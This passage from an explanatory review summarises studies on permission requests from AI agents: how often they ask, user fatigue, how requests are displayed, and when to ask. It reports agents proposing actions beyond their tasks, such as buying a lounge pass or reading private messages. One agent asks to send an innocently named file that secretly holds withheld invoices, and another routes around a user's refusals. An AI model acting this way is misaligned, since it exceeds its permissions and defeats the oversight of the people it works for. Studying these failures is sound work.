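The third column makes the limits look better than they are because it includes reward the agents would have earned without asking anything. Agents with no limit earned about 49 points out of 100, but they would have earned about 35 without asking. Agents limited to one question kept 86% of the total reward but only half of what questions could add. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without setting a limit, cut the cost by only 16%.

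Choosing better questions also helped. Zhang and colleagues had some agents check each question against a record of what the user had already said. With the same limits, this reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13%, with little loss of reward. The check removed 20% of the least worthwhile questions but only 5% of the most worthwhile. On telephone-support tasks with no limit, one older model asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while a newer one asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

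Another AI model simulated the users in this study, so none of them could get tired. The formula gives the tenth question the same penalty as an identical first one, so it doesn't account for the harm that a question does to later answers. The limits applied only to optional questions, mostly about what the user wanted, and not to confirmations that the task's rules required. The study therefore shows that agents can do much of their work with fewer questions, but not that people examine dangerous requests more carefully when they get fewer requests.

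### Fewer requests and more approvals

An experiment from August 2026 gives a reason to doubt that they do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through the same simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten for the person to decide. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

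| | Approve each action | Automatic filter | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Requests about overreaching actions, per person | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Share of those requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Share of all overreaching actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |

People who had set their own rules saw the fewest requests about overreaching actions and approved the largest share of those requests. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They had approved, when asked, 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

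The 67% is not quite a fair comparison, because the people most opposed to an action could rule it out in advance and never see a request. But that does not affect the bottom row, which counts every overreaching action, including those that a rule blocked, so the gap of about 20 percentage points between the first and third groups remains. Yan added 19 people to the third group after random assignment had ended, but the original participants alone gave a slightly larger gap.

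Yan's experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the danger. Some of the actions were also fairly harmless, such as telephoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. But when the assistant asked to take overreaching actions that participants had earlier said it should never take, they approved 24 of the 56.

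The automatic filter is a cleaner test of the advice to ask less often. It cut the requests from 18 to 10 and raised the share that concerned overreaching actions from 39% to 70%. If people had been discounting requests because so many were false alarms, they should have become more suspicious of each one. But people in this group approved slightly more of the overreaching actions than people who saw every request, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

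This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that care declines after 50 requests. Eighteen requests in about eleven minutes are unlikely to exhaust anyone, so the first group's attention may not have declined. Cutting the number of requests can prevent fatigue without making a fresh person more careful. The rules also did not clearly save time, because setting them took up much of the time people saved by answering fewer requests.

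### What a request shows

Even an attentive person can miss a danger that the request doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoices the user wanted to withhold.

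In their experiment, published in November, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four displays:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
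| The same facts, with a sentence on what the action would do | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Giving people more information cut unsafe approvals by more than half. Most of the improvement came from providing the facts, however they were arranged. Arranging them around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people for each display, the adjusted difference between the last two rows could be anything from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The arrangement made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved seven of 30 such requests with each display.

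These people were looking for unsafe requests and found them in every second request. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, people who behaved as they did with the best display would reject about 140 harmless requests for each unsafe one. Few would keep checking so carefully for long. Hossain and colleagues expect that getting used to the requests would then become the main risk, but they did not test for it.

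Better displays also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 with the best display. A principal has time for the extra care only if the agent asks less often, so it works best to both improve the requests and reduce their number.

### What practitioners say about their own attention

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time.

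People are poor judges of their own attention, so 48% is probably too high. The interviews are more useful for suggesting the cause. One practitioner called reading and approving each request exhausting, which sounds like fatigue. Another had worried about permissions at first but noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones, and said, "So after that, I stopped caring," which is closer to discounting. A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of an agent meant to save time. People like the third might keep rejecting requests carefully if there were fewer, whereas people like the second would first need to see requests that differed from the harmless ones.

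Attention also depends on the action requested. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater control of the computer, and 64% at requests they did not expect. If these self-reports are accurate, people can still spot a dangerous request among routine ones, provided it looks different. Anthropic's testers mostly missed even a clearly dangerous command, though they had less reason to look for one.

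Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what people want. Yan proposes a system that detects a pattern in a user's answers, such as always approving messages to the same recipient, and offers to turn it into a rule. If the user approved those messages without reading them, the rule would let later ones through unread too. The user would still have to confirm the rule, but a tired user may approve that request as well.

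A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. One practitioner refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the refusals. The agent may have treated each refusal as covering a single command, when the practitioner meant to rule out the whole approach. If an agent avoids the refused command but ignores the intention behind the refusal, reading its requests carefully is pointless.

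### When to ask

Researchers have studied the timing of requests much less than their number or content. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a request gets more attention early in a session than after 50 others, so the most dangerous actions should come first, as in Turan's model. None of these studies tested whether a break restores attention, or how long a break reviewers would need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that organisations rotate reviewers and train them to recognise their own fatigue. They also argue that long use of AI erodes the skills reviewers need, in which case rest alone would not be enough.

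Another option is to ask for approval once, at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together. Before then, the agent can inspect what each command did and undo its own mistakes. Agents corrected the damage themselves in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. But one long review could be as tiring as many short ones. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm steps along the way, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

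A review at the end also can't recover a password that the agent has already read or sent to somebody, so Zhong and colleagues' system still asks before it opens sensitive files. It is reasonable to leave changes the user can undo for a single review, and to ask before any action that nobody can undo, giving the user enough information to judge it. An automatic check can deal with much of the rest. For the few requests that remain, there is good evidence that showing people the facts helps, but little evidence yet that they will still be reading when a dangerous request comes after months of harmless ones.
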